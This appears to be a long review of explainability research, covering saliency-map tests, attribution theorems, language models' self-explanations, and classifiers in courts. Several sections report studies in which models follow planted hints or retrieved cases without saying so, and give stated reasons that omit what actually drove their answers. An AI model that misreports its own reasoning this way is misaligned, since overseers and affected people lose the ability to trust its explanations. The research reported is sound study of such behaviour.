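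Editing the pictures confirmed what the heatmaps had suggested, that the older classifier relied on the tag to identify horses. Removing the tag considerably weakened the older classifier's "horse" answer but had almost no effect on the deep network. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The deep network also relied on a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers padded the borders of the others, and for aeroplanes this padding was usually plain blue. The network had learned to treat such borders as a sign of an aeroplane, and its output changed strongly when the researchers padded the pictures differently. They missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories, and found it only after a program sorted the heatmaps into clusters, one of which consisted of aeroplane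 pictures with bright borders.

### Whether a heatmap depends on the network

A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any network, produces pictures that look very similar to some saliency maps. They proposed two tests.

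In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the maps changed. The maps made from plain slopes changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the slopes at the last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero on the way back and produces much cleaner pictures, stayed the same even when all the weights were random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores soon had no relation to the original ones.

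In the second test, they trained networks to memorise randomly shuffled labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients still produced maps that someone could mistake for a legitimate explanation. Integrated gradients multiplies the accumulated slopes by the difference between each pixel and the baseline. On a black background this difference is zero everywhere except on the digit, so the digit appears in the map whatever the network has learned.

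Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of task could have produced these results. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it. A good method would then give similar maps for both. They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. The method also passed when they placed two photographs side by side and only one determined the label.

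Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but in these tasks they knew what a correct map should show. Their reply shows that guided backpropagation does depend on the network in some tasks. That result doesn't help someone with an ordinary photograph, who cannot tell whether a highlighted bird reflects the network or just the picture. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that passing such a test is too weak a requirement to show which method is better. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, finds the same sequence in explanation methods for text and for graphs: a method looks good in simple demonstrations, later tests cast doubt on it, and researchers then disagree about the tests.

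### Credit for a feature that predicts nothing

Even an explanation that describes the model correctly can mislead someone who reads it as information about the world. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model has to correct for age, so age gets a high importance score. They call such a feature a suppressor.

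In the simplest version, the outcome $Y$ and the suppressor $X_2$ are independent, and the model receives both $X_2$ and $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model adds the two features, because $X_1 + X_2 = Y$. Slopes, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals all assign importance to $X_2$, although $X_2$ alone does not help predict $Y$.

This describes the model correctly, since changing only the number entered for $X_2$ would change the output. But a doctor who knows that age does not affect the disease might reject a good model after seeing age near the top of the list. Advice based on the explanation could also fail, because if someone actually raised $X_2$ by 1, $X_1$ would fall by 1 and the output would stay the same.

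### When attributions are no better than guessing

Models A and B were built to share an explanation. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such pairs exist for every question of a certain kind. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- Complete: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline data.
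- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. Suppose someone wants to use such scores to decide between two possible behaviours near a particular case, for example whether the output would rise or fall if the person's income were slightly higher. Let specificity be the probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity the probability of recognising the second, each taken for the model on which the person does worst. For any way of drawing the conclusion from the scores,

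$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so nobody who relies on the scores alone has a better guarantee than a coin toss.

If a model has only one feature, for example, completeness makes that feature's score equal to the output minus the average output. If the output at a person's income is 0.8 and the average is 0.5, the score is 0.3, whether the output is rising or falling at that income. Both are possible because a flexible model can adjust its outputs at other incomes to keep the average at 0.5.

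The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the case and that some of the baseline data lie outside the range the question is about. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave as specified near the case and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized networks with the usual activation function can do this. The theorem does not hold for linear models, because their behaviour can be determined exactly from the scores. Nor does it show that completeness and linearity are incompatible, although some later papers have summarised it that way.

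The guarantee concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how well attributions work for the kinds of networks people train. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. The tests measured whether attributions could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because the questions were about small changes, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. However, the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they are weak evidence about whether a heatmap can highlight a region as large as the tag on the horse pictures.

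### What an explanation allows its reader to rule out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask a more general question: what does someone learn from an explanation that they did not already know from the prediction? Their framework, in a version from November 2026, starts with the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all models that the recipient considers possible. The prediction $f(x_0)$ narrows this set, and the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$ may narrow it further:

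$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$
$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

An explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other cases, there is some chance that it rules out a combination of outputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. If the recipient knows only that the model is either A or B, the SHAP scores at (1, 1) rule out nothing. But if they know that the model is a weighted sum, the slopes and the prediction together determine the model.

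Günther and colleagues proved results of both kinds for four types of explanation. The table uses decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes/no questions. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions used for any one case.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | any smooth function | a function whose slopes are limited and cannot change abruptly |
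| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |

The negative results all have a similar cause. A slope describes the function at one point, and a sufficiently flexible function can have that slope there and take any values a short distance away. SHAP uses more of the function, but only its overall average and its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the person's own. A deep enough tree can satisfy those constraints and still give any outputs on the sample. A tree with at most three questions cannot do this, because it can produce at most eight different outputs. Collecting more explanations does not help, since a flexible enough model can match any finite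 number of them.

Two types of explanation are informative even for very flexible models. An anchor with exactly 100% precision guarantees the label throughout a region. The closest possible counterfactual does too, because every case nearer to the original must have the original label. In practice, the search methods used to find counterfactuals cannot guarantee that they have found the closest one.

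A provider can also make an explanation informative by adding a guarantee about the model. Suppose positive scores mean "accept" and negative scores mean "refuse", and an accepted applicant learns that a changed application would have scored −0.4. By itself, this score describes only the changed application. If the provider also guarantees that the score never changes by more than 2 per unit of distance, the model would also refuse every application less than 0.2 units from the changed one.

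By this definition, an explanation counts as informative even if it rules out very little, so the positive results don't show that an explanation is useful. The negative results use a strict standard, what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Real networks are not arbitrary functions, and because training favours simple functions, they may be unlikely to behave wildly between similar cases. Günther and colleagues leave reasoning from probabilities to future work, and their results cover only data in tables. Adversarial examples give less reason for optimism about images.

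### Rankings that change with retraining

People also use attributions to rank features by their overall importance to a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated, no ranking can simultaneously reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order.

If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run an equally accurate model that relies more on the second. A ranking of the features must then change between the models, misdescribe one of them, or rank the features as tied. In the extreme case, the order flips in half of all retrainings. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, where SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20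 retrainings. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

Their remedy is to average the scores over 25 or more separately trained models and to report ties. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features are useful in general, but not a refused applicant, because the bank used one particular model, and that model may really have relied on income. The instability comes from training, as it did in Liao and Liang's small transformers.

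### Asking the model a definite question

Many people who use these methods find them helpful. In the survey for *Position*, 53% had used explanations to debug models, 44% said the methods had helped significantly and another 32% moderately. But 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had either not checked whether it reflected the model or had assumed that it did. The respondents all had experience with such methods, so they may be more favourable than most. A misleading heatmap also does less harm in debugging, where it wastes an engineer's afternoon, than when someone relies on it to challenge a decision and may not get a second chance.

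For many questions, running the model again is more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that enough runs can determine whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Suppose ten pixels contain a watermark, and the model's output can never change faster than its inputs do. If changing those pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A computer can often do this quickly, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, and the calculation again requires a known limit on how fast the output can change. A single run can answer a narrower question, such as whether a defendant's risk score would be the same without a conviction that a clerk entered by mistake.

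Several of the critics want researchers to begin with such questions. *Position* examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences and found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Haufe and colleagues recommend first stating the problem a method is supposed to solve, then testing the method on data where the right answer is known. Their suppressor example and Yona and Greenfeld's digits with added shapes are both tests of this kind.

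Direct queries work only for someone who already knows which feature to test. For example, nobody would have thought to test the padding of the aeroplane pictures if the heatmaps had not drawn attention to the borders.

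## Explanations that language models give for their own classifications

If the classifier is a language model, someone who doesn't know which feature to test can ask it to explain its classification. The model can label a patient as high risk and give reasons in the same reply. Anyone can read these reasons and ask follow-up questions. But good reasons for a label may have little to do with how the model arrived at it.

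### Why the stated reason may not be the operative one

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. If the label comes first, the probability of the whole reply is

$$P(\text{label, reasons} \mid \text{case}) = P(\text{label} \mid \text{case}) \times P(\text{reasons} \mid \text{case, label}).$$

Training adjusts both factors. It makes the model more likely to give the kind of reasons people write to justify such a label, but ordinary training never checks whether those reasons match the computation that produced the label. A model can therefore become very good at justifying labels, including wrong ones. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The label can then depend on the written reasoning, but it can also depend directly on the case.

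Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it partly used memorised patterns, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was that it added digit by digit and carried. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that this explanation leaves out the memorised patterns. People usually explain addition by describing the digit-by-digit method, so the training text probably contains that explanation many times.

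Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it includes every factor that was important in producing the answer and correctly describes how those factors are connected. It doesn't have to list every internal step.

### Hints that changed the answer

In the best-known tests of faithfulness, researchers plant a cue and check whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. They reordered the options in the examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models never mentioned the position in their explanations, but gave detailed reasons for whichever answer they had chosen.

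In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They added hints such as "the answer is C" to the questions. The models usually gave the suggested answer, though they would often have chosen another without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another test that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Training for reasoning seems to make models mention hints more often, but the rate also varies considerably between tests.

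Lindsey and colleagues traced a model's internal computation in one such case, a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a multi-step derivation that ended in 4, but internally it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

Disclosure also depends on which part of the output people see. *Lie to Me* (2026) searched the outputs of 12 reasoning models for keywords that acknowledged the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces contained them, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keywords are a crude measure, since a model can mention a hint without attributing its answer to it. Still, someone who saw only the final answers would usually not have learned about the hint. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted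 reasoning into the traces themselves. This reliably changed the models' answers, but most models seldom disclosed it, especially when the inserted reasoning was extreme.

Barez and colleagues cite a warning that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The tests also cover only the planted hint, so a model that always mentioned it could still misdescribe everything else that influenced its answer. Despite the evidence of unfaithfulness, many researchers treat a model's stated reasoning as an account of what the model does. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on that assumption. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did.

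### Predicting a model's other answers

Newer models increasingly ignore planted cues, so tests that rely on those cues have little to measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict how the model will classify similar cases. It tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families in January 2026.

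Each model read a short description of a case, chose between two labels and explained its choice. Six tasks were to predict heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, a person's income, whether an employee would soon leave and whether a bank's customer would accept an offer. The seventh consisted of traffic dilemmas. The researchers then paired each case with a similar one. For the six prediction tasks, they used another record from the same dataset, so that its combination of features was realistic, and it differed from the original in at most two features.

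Five language models acted as predictors. They saw the first case, the tested model's answer to it and the second case, and predicted its answer to the second. They did this once without the explanation and once with it, for 7,000 pairs of cases. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the normalised simulatability gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

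Suppose the predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them. They have gained 6 percentage points out of a possible 20, so the gain is 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions less accurate. The table shows a small and a large model from each family. The last column gives the share of explanations with which all five predictors were wrong.

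| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
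| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Very small models explained themselves poorly, but size made little difference beyond that. The gain rose with each increase in model size in the Qwen family, but a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters had the highest gain. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models showed no clear trend.

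The gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the traffic dilemmas, where several models had negative gains. The lowest gain that Mayne and colleagues quote is −30.4%, for Gemma 3 12B. Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. A predictor that always chose Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, more than twice the actual one.

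For the Qwen models, the researchers also tried giving predictors the reasoning traces instead of the explanations. The explanations were more useful, although reasoning traces disclose hints far more often. The traces were over five times as long on average, so the predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant information.

To test whether a model's explanation of its own answer contains anything that another model could not supply, the researchers swapped explanations between models from different families that had given the same answer. In every family, the gain from a model's own explanation was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the gain from a swapped one. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had been there for less than three years, while Sonnet's stressed her low salary and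 junior position for someone of her age and education. The models then considered a second employee, who had been there for three to five years and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers about the second employee when given each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

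### Explanations that misled every predictor

In one of the traffic dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. Its explanation was that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and reversed its choice in the same way. The models answered each question only once, so one reversal could be chance, but two are less likely to be.

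In another case, which resembles a decision about a real person, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in a managerial job earned more than $50,000 a year. Its explanation named her occupation as the dominant factor and discussed the pay gap between men and women, but did not mention race or marital status. The model predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman whose description was otherwise the same. Someone who read only the first explanation would have no reason to suspect that race or marital status mattered.

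This case does not seem to reflect a general tendency to hide the use of race. Across the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead all the predictors when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age changed. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter for the task.

The figures of about 6% to 15% may somewhat overstate how often explanations mislead, because they include every case in which all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation, even if the predictors would have been wrong without it.

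### Asking what would have changed the answer

A model can also explain a classification with a counterfactual, such as "I would have predicted low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110". Unlike a general reason, this is easy to check by giving the model the changed case in a new conversation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this check on seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They used cases with only two to four features, such as age and education, and collected each model's answer for every possible combination of values, so they could find the smallest change that would have altered the label.

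When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but the change was usually far larger than necessary. To explain why a house would not sell for over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 responded in 46% of cases with the largest house the data allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This would have changed the label, but the homeowner learns almost nothing from it. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any task.

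In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues got more favourable results, although they used older models. They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit a text as little as possible so that their own classification of it would change. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. For film reviews, the success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Across both tasks, each doubling in model size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points.

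The two studies measure different things. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same, and had no way to find the smallest change that would have reversed the label. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes only one word of a review, but it changes the meaning a lot and can easily reverse the label. Their results show that larger models can find words that affect their own answers, but the 2025 results show that models fail to identify how large a change is needed, which is what an applicant just below a threshold would want to know.

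Kalyvas and colleagues also found that an explanation can match human judgments of the evidence more closely without becoming more faithful. In one version, the model first listed the words behind its label and then changed only those words. For Qwen 2.5 32B on film reviews, the share of edits that fell on passages people had marked as evidence rose from 43% to 60%, but the share of edited reviews that changed the model's label fell from 92% to 82%.

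### Whether a useful explanation states the cause

*Self-CTRL* (2026) argues that explanations should be judged by how well they predict a model's behavior. Its example is a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". An accurate explanation of this rule lets a supervisor predict when the model will refuse too much or too little, regardless of how the network implements the rule.

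But an explanation can help with prediction and still name the wrong cause. Suppose a model grants loans based only on postcode but always gives income as the reason, and that in 90% of similar cases, postcode and income lead to the same answer. An observer who predicts 80% of the answers correctly without the explanation could reach 90% by using income. The gain would be 50%, more than any of the 18 models achieved, although the stated reason is false. Income would be a surface regularity for the observer, just as grass is for a network that has to recognise cows, and predictions based on it would fail for a poor applicant in a rich district. Mayne and colleagues took their similar cases from real data, so the cases are realistic but also preserve many such correlations.

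Conversely, a true explanation may not help an observer predict a model's answers. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation was that it had chosen arbitrarily because the question required a choice. Even if this was true, it could not have helped anyone predict the next answer.

Part of the measured gain also has little to do with reasons. Without explanations, the predictors expected the tested model to change its answer too often. When it gave the same answer to both cases, they wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With explanations, they made this mistake only 12% to 20% of the time. Any text that argues firmly for the first answer might have a similar effect. The swapped explanations, which test this, preserved between 88% and 95% of the gain in each family. Only a small part of the gain therefore depended on which model wrote the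 explanation, though the swapped explanations were not necessarily wrong, since the models may have had similar reasons for the same answer.

Mayne and colleagues attribute that small part to privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an outsider lacks. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for such access and found no evidence of it. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. After training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues' result, because the models were small and answered yes-or-no questions after special training.

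Another problem is that language models used as predictors can score well without an explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the labels that a text classifier would give. On several datasets, the models were right more than 70% of the time when given only the task and the label names, and explanations changed their predictions only slightly. They seem to have mostly solved the task themselves. Mayne and colleagues subtract what the predictors can do without an explanation, so this should not inflate the gains they report. But without such a comparison, a high score is not evidence that an explanation is good.

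Other measures of faithfulness do not settle the question either. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, compared the input words that most influenced a model's answer with those that most influenced its explanation. For a Llama model answering common-sense questions, the average rank correlation was 0.18 when they measured influence with LIME and 0.42 with a version of integrated gradients. Agreement was no better for correct answers than for wrong ones. Training the model to score better under one method did not improve its score under the other. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, also found that measures of faithfulness can give substantially different results for the same explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that many existing tests do not suit language models, because both answers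 and explanations can vary when the same model gets the same input twice.

A more direct way to test a stated cause is to change it and run the model many times. Karvonen and colleagues automated this for unexpected behaviour in real conversations. For example, when given a short piece of code that produces random numbers between 2 and 11, Gemma 3 27B usually gave the range as 2 to 9. An investigating model proposed that the names "max" and "min" in the code caused the error. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only one after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b". A full investigation took 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2.

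## Reliability in courts and clinics, and the case for readable models

Courts and hospitals use classifiers, or are considering them, for decisions that affect people's freedom and health. Their data contain surface regularities, as photographs of cows do, and a held-out test can fail to reveal them in the same way. The two main safeguards for people who depend on such a classifier are checking its answers against what happens later and insisting on an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its whole decision rule.

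### Predicting judgments from their own text

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated the rights of a person who complains to it. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these decisions from the text of 584 cases about inhuman treatment, fair trials and private life. The Court had found a violation in half of the cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best classifier was right 79% of the time. It was a linear model rather than a deep network, and it added up a weight for each common phrase or topic in the text.

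The most useful single part of the text was the account of what had happened to the applicant, which alone gave about 76% accuracy. The legal arguments gave only 62%, though 360 of the cases had no legal arguments section. Aletras and colleagues cautiously took this as support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules.

However, the Court itself writes the account of the facts, as part of the judgment. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Court may choose its wording to fit the outcome. They thought the problem was limited, because the Court mostly relies on facts that national courts have established and the parties seldom dispute.

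In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) tested how much the wording matters. They point out that the earlier study's input still contained some of the Court's own arguments, which referred to the outcome. For some complaints, the Court publishes a summary of the applicant's account, often years before the judgment, so that the government can respond. The researchers trained the same types of model on the same cases, once with the facts from the judgment and once with the earlier summary.

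The table compares a linear model with H-BERT, a transformer adapted to long documents. The F-score reflects both how often a model is right when it assigns a label and what share of the cases that should get the label do get it. Each figure is the average F-score over the two labels, and a perfect score is 1.

| Year of judgment | Linear model, facts from judgment | Linear model, earlier summary | H-BERT, facts from judgment | H-BERT, earlier summary |
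|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

From 2016 to 2019, the deep network beat the linear model by 0.05 to 0.13 on text from the judgments, but by at most 0.02 on the earlier summaries. Its advantage therefore came almost entirely from text that nobody has before the decision. But part of the drop occurred because the earlier summaries give only the applicant's side and leave out facts that emerged later. Length doesn't explain the drop, because shortening the facts from the judgments made little difference to the linear model. Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain the results for 2020.

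Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers that set out to predict court decisions and found only 12 that used suitable data from before the decision. Some papers reported accuracies of up to 99%, but only one of those that predicted from suitable text exceeded 70%. A lawyer advising a client cannot use a model that needs the judge's account of the facts, because the judge has not written it yet.

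Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tried to remove phrases that reveal the outcome. They used short summaries of judgments to predict whether claims before the UK Employment Tribunal had succeeded, failed or ended in some other way. Their best model was a linear model based on 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model flagged 200 of these phrases, such as "claimant failed to", as hints of the outcome. The scores are F-scores out of 100, averaged over the three outcomes.

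| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
| Trained on all phrases, tested without the 200 | 60.9 |
| Trained and tested without the 200 | 61.6 |
| Law PhD students given the same summaries | about 51 |

The flagged phrases alone were enough for a fairly good score, but the model scored almost as well without them. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use such hints when they are available, and that judgments also contain other useful information.

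The second conclusion depends on the list of 200 phrases, which is not very reliable. A law professor agreed with the language model on only 53% of a sample of 30 phrases. The list includes "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the name of a type of claim, so both sides know it from the start. If the list also missed some revealing phrases, the retrained model could still have used them.

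### Language models that decide cases

A language model can also apply the law to a case rather than predict what a court decided. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A woman had been badly injured as a passenger in a friend's car, and her pain and other non-economic losses came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. GPT-5 had to decide which state's law applied.

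In some versions the court was in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it was in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers took this to be the state where both friends lived. They also swapped the two states and varied which friend seemed more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

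GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Its answer changed when a legally relevant fact changed, but not when only the sympathetic details did. This is good evidence of what the answer depended on, because the researchers varied each factor separately. But the 200 runs were repetitions of eight versions of a single case, so we can infer little from them about how GPT-5 would handle other cases.

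An older model, GPT-4.1, gave the expected answer in every South Dakota run and no Wyoming run, or half of its runs overall. It seems to have applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of the court's own rule, rather than guessing. It would have scored perfectly on a test with only South Dakota cases.

The judges' low score does not necessarily mean that they judged badly. They applied the cap in 31% of their decisions, compared with 46% in the expected answers. Perhaps they thought the cap unjust to someone so badly hurt. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer. If it allows discretion, some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate decisions, and the experiment cannot establish whether GPT-5 would be a better judge.

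In an earlier experiment, Posner and Saran (2026, *Judge AI*) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case. The model tended to follow precedent, and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic had no significant effect. Among 31 federal judges who had decided the same appeal, sympathy had a significant effect and precedent did not. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so people's stated reasons can also leave out what influenced them.

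The researchers then told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take this into account. Sympathy still had no significant effect on its decisions, but the strong effect of precedent disappeared. Its written reasons still referred to precedent 89% of the time, so someone who read only those reasons would not have noticed the change.

Two other tests looked for irrelevant influences. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that models often scored higher on bar-exam questions when they saw only the answer options than when they had to recognise that none of the options was valid. It concludes that the models had learned the conventions of the exam instead of the law. The comparison gives this conclusion some support, but recognising that no option is valid may be harder for other reasons too.

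*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) asked seven models to decide requests under written rules and showed them similar past cases. Four followed the recorded outcomes of very similar cases, and one of these models, DeepSeek, did so even when told not to rely on them. A model that follows past outcomes could repeat an official's old mistake. The study detected no such tendency in two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

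Bex and Prakken (2021) argue in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* that a predicted outcome can help a judge with an individual case only if it comes with a legal justification, and that only the justification should matter. A judge could check this justification without trusting the model that wrote it, as with proofs written by AI models.

### What the COMPAS score shows

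The best-known algorithm in criminal justice is COMPAS, a commercial tool at issue in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis* that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It is a conventional statistical score based on a person's record and answers to a questionnaire, not a deep network. It is opaque because the company keeps the formula secret, though it is often cited as an example of opaque artificial intelligence.

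Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with simpler predictors in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They used records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police had arrested each person again within two years.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Linear model with seven features | 66.6% |
| Linear model with age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |
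| Nonlinear model with seven features | 65.2% |

Predicting "no new arrest" for everyone would have been right about 55% of the time. People without legal training did about as well as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid showed short descriptions of 1,000 of the defendants to volunteers recruited online, with 20 people judging each defendant. The majority answer was right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS.

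In this comparison, a secret formula was no more accurate than a model using two features that anyone can look up. The result provides little evidence about deep networks, because none of the predictors was one. The nonlinear model did no better than the linear ones, which suggests that a more complicated model could extract little more from these seven features. A network with richer data might do better. Nobody has found two readable features that classify photographs as well as a network does.

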